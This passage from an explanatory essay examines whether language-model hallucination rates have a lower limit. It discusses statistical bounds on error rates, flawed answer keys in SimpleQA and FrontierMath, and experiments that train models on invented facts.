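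The fitted curve approaches perfect accuracy as models grow, but only because Smith and colleagues chose a formula with that property. They say the data are consistent with this formula but don't show that it is the right one. With 40% of the variation unexplained, it would be hard to rule out a similar curve that levels off at 95% accuracy. The prompt also asked for ten references and no commentary, which left models little room to abstain, so the trend describes models that have to answer.

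A single trend can also combine errors that behave differently. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that they should have declined. On requests for something theoretically impossible, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On requests involving something plausible that doesn't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the requests involved invented software packages on two popular registries, the largest models still fabricated on 85% of prompts. The average rate across all these requests could keep falling for years because models improved on the theoretically impossible ones, even if errors on invented names hardly changed.

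Epoch AI, a research institute, faced the same difficulty when it estimated a limit on success rather than error. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), it tested GPT-5 in 32 runs on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the first run and 46% at least once across all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, so Epoch estimated that the total would level off below 50%. It acknowledged that the total might instead keep growing very slowly without limit. The estimate also applied only to GPT-5, and Epoch projected that newer models would score 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026.

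### The limit on proving that errors are absent

A perfect test score would not show that a model's error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n checked answers contain no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

To show that a model errs less than once in a million answers, someone would have to check three million answers and find no errors. If they found one error, they would have to check about 4.7 million. If the model abstained on half the questions, the test would need twice as many questions as answers.

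In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models gave 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the text they were given, and never invented an answer. By the 3/n rule, the fabrication rate on such questions is below about 0.05%. The bound is weaker if the same questions recurred across models and formats, because the responses would not be independent. It also does not apply to questions that a model has to answer from memory.

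Epoch's experiment shows the same limit for successes. Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems the model had never solved, and it still solved none of them. The chance of success per attempt on any one of those problems could still be as high as 3%. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

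A floor of a stated size is much easier to refute. For example, 300 correct answers in a row would be strong evidence against the claim that no model can have an error rate below 1% at a given coverage. But no number of correct answers can refute the claim that there is some floor, however small.

### When the answer key is wrong

Checking millions of answers also requires a nearly perfect judge. A judge that marked one in 1,000 correct answers as wrong would report about 3,000 errors in three million answers from a perfect model.

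Mistakes in answer keys can look like a floor. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that models never give those wrong answers. True error rates of 10%, 5.8%, 3.4% and 2.0% would then be measured as 12.7%, 8.6%, 6.3% and 4.9%. The measured rate would level off near 3% even as the true rate approached zero. Abstention wouldn't remove these apparent errors, since a model that abstains only when uncertain would still give the correct answers it is confident in.

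Audits have found larger problems than that. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates from SimpleQA and balanced its topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed with each other or with the answer key. They also corrected some other answers and set acceptable ranges for numerical ones. For example, the key gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct.

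These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 on a measure that combines accuracy across all questions with accuracy on the questions the model answered. To leave more room for improvement, Haas and colleagues then removed questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

The 12% figure may overstate the problem in the original SimpleQA. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those on which three leading models had all been marked wrong. That favours hard questions, but also questions with a wrong answer key, because good models will all tend to be marked wrong on those.

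FrontierMath had more errors still. When Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how many problems were within models' reach, it allowed for faults in 10% of them, although it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some of the apparent limit in the 2025 estimate may therefore have come from errors in the test rather than from the models.

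*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, by backlist, reports that scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly similar. A flawed answer key can still show which of two models is better, since it penalises both, but it can't show how close either is to zero errors. To measure that, experts would have to re-examine every answer marked wrong, without knowing which answer came from the model and which from the key. They would also need to check a sample of the answers marked right, in case a model and the key share a mistake.

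### An experiment with invented facts

Researchers can avoid faulty answer keys by inventing the facts. They can also control how often the training data states each fact, which nobody can do for facts about the real world. The most informative feasible experiment would be to train models from scratch on invented facts and separately vary repetition, memory, retrieval and the reward for abstaining.

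Researchers could invent 100,000 people with 30 random details each, which would give three million questions that a program can mark. Some people would never appear in the training text, and others would appear once, ten times or 100 times. Ordinary text would make up the rest of the training text, so that every model trained on the same amount. The researchers would train models of several sizes, post-train copies of each with different penalties for errors, and test every copy with and without retrieval. For each copy, they would plot a separate error-coverage curve for each level of repetition.

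The pattern of errors would indicate their cause. If a small model makes errors about people who appear 100 times in its training data and a large one doesn't, the small model's limited memory is the likely cause. If even the large model makes errors about people who appear once, but not about those who appear 100 times, it has had too little training on the rarer ones. If a model invents details about people who never appear in the data, but stops when post-training penalises errors, it could already detect that they were unfamiliar, but its earlier training hadn't rewarded abstaining. Errors that remain with retrieval would have to come from the search or from misreading the documents.

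The strongest evidence for a floor would be an error curve that rose from zero at low coverage in every model without retrieval, even with large models, frequent repetition and heavy penalties. If the error-free stretch instead grew with model size until it covered nearly all the facts in the training data, there would be little reason to expect a floor for facts that a model has seen often.

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) have already run parts of this experiment. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, they trained models of increasing size on a dataset whose contents they fully controlled, and counted only hallucinations about facts that appeared word for word in the training data. To hallucinate on no more than 5% of that data, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size earlier research had found to use computation most efficiently. They also found that larger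 models' hallucinations were harder to detect. If these results hold generally, larger models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to withhold.

Miao and Kearns varied repetition, and the *TruthRL* experiments varied the reward for abstaining. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues varied the number of facts and the memory available to store them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to link each random name to one of ten labels, using adapters of different sizes, and measured errors on seen and unseen names separately. Errors on seen names rose with the number of facts, but larger adapters could learn more facts before this happened. Errors on unseen names stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten labels.

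They also found that a model can store a fact well enough to answer one question about it but not another. A different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, began to fail on reworded questions at a smaller number of facts than on directly phrased ones. When several questions depended on the same fact, the model could handle more questions before errors rose, which supports counting independent facts rather than questions.

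Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adapter size is only a rough proxy for memory. Their models also had knowledge from earlier training, and the results give error rates without separate figures for abstention. None of these experiments varies all four factors together, so none can show how much error remains when a model has enough memory, enough repetition and a good reason to abstain.

Even the full experiment would not show how many of people's questions concern arbitrary facts, or how many of those facts a real training set repeats often enough. Finding out would require a random sample of new questions from users, with experts checking every answer.
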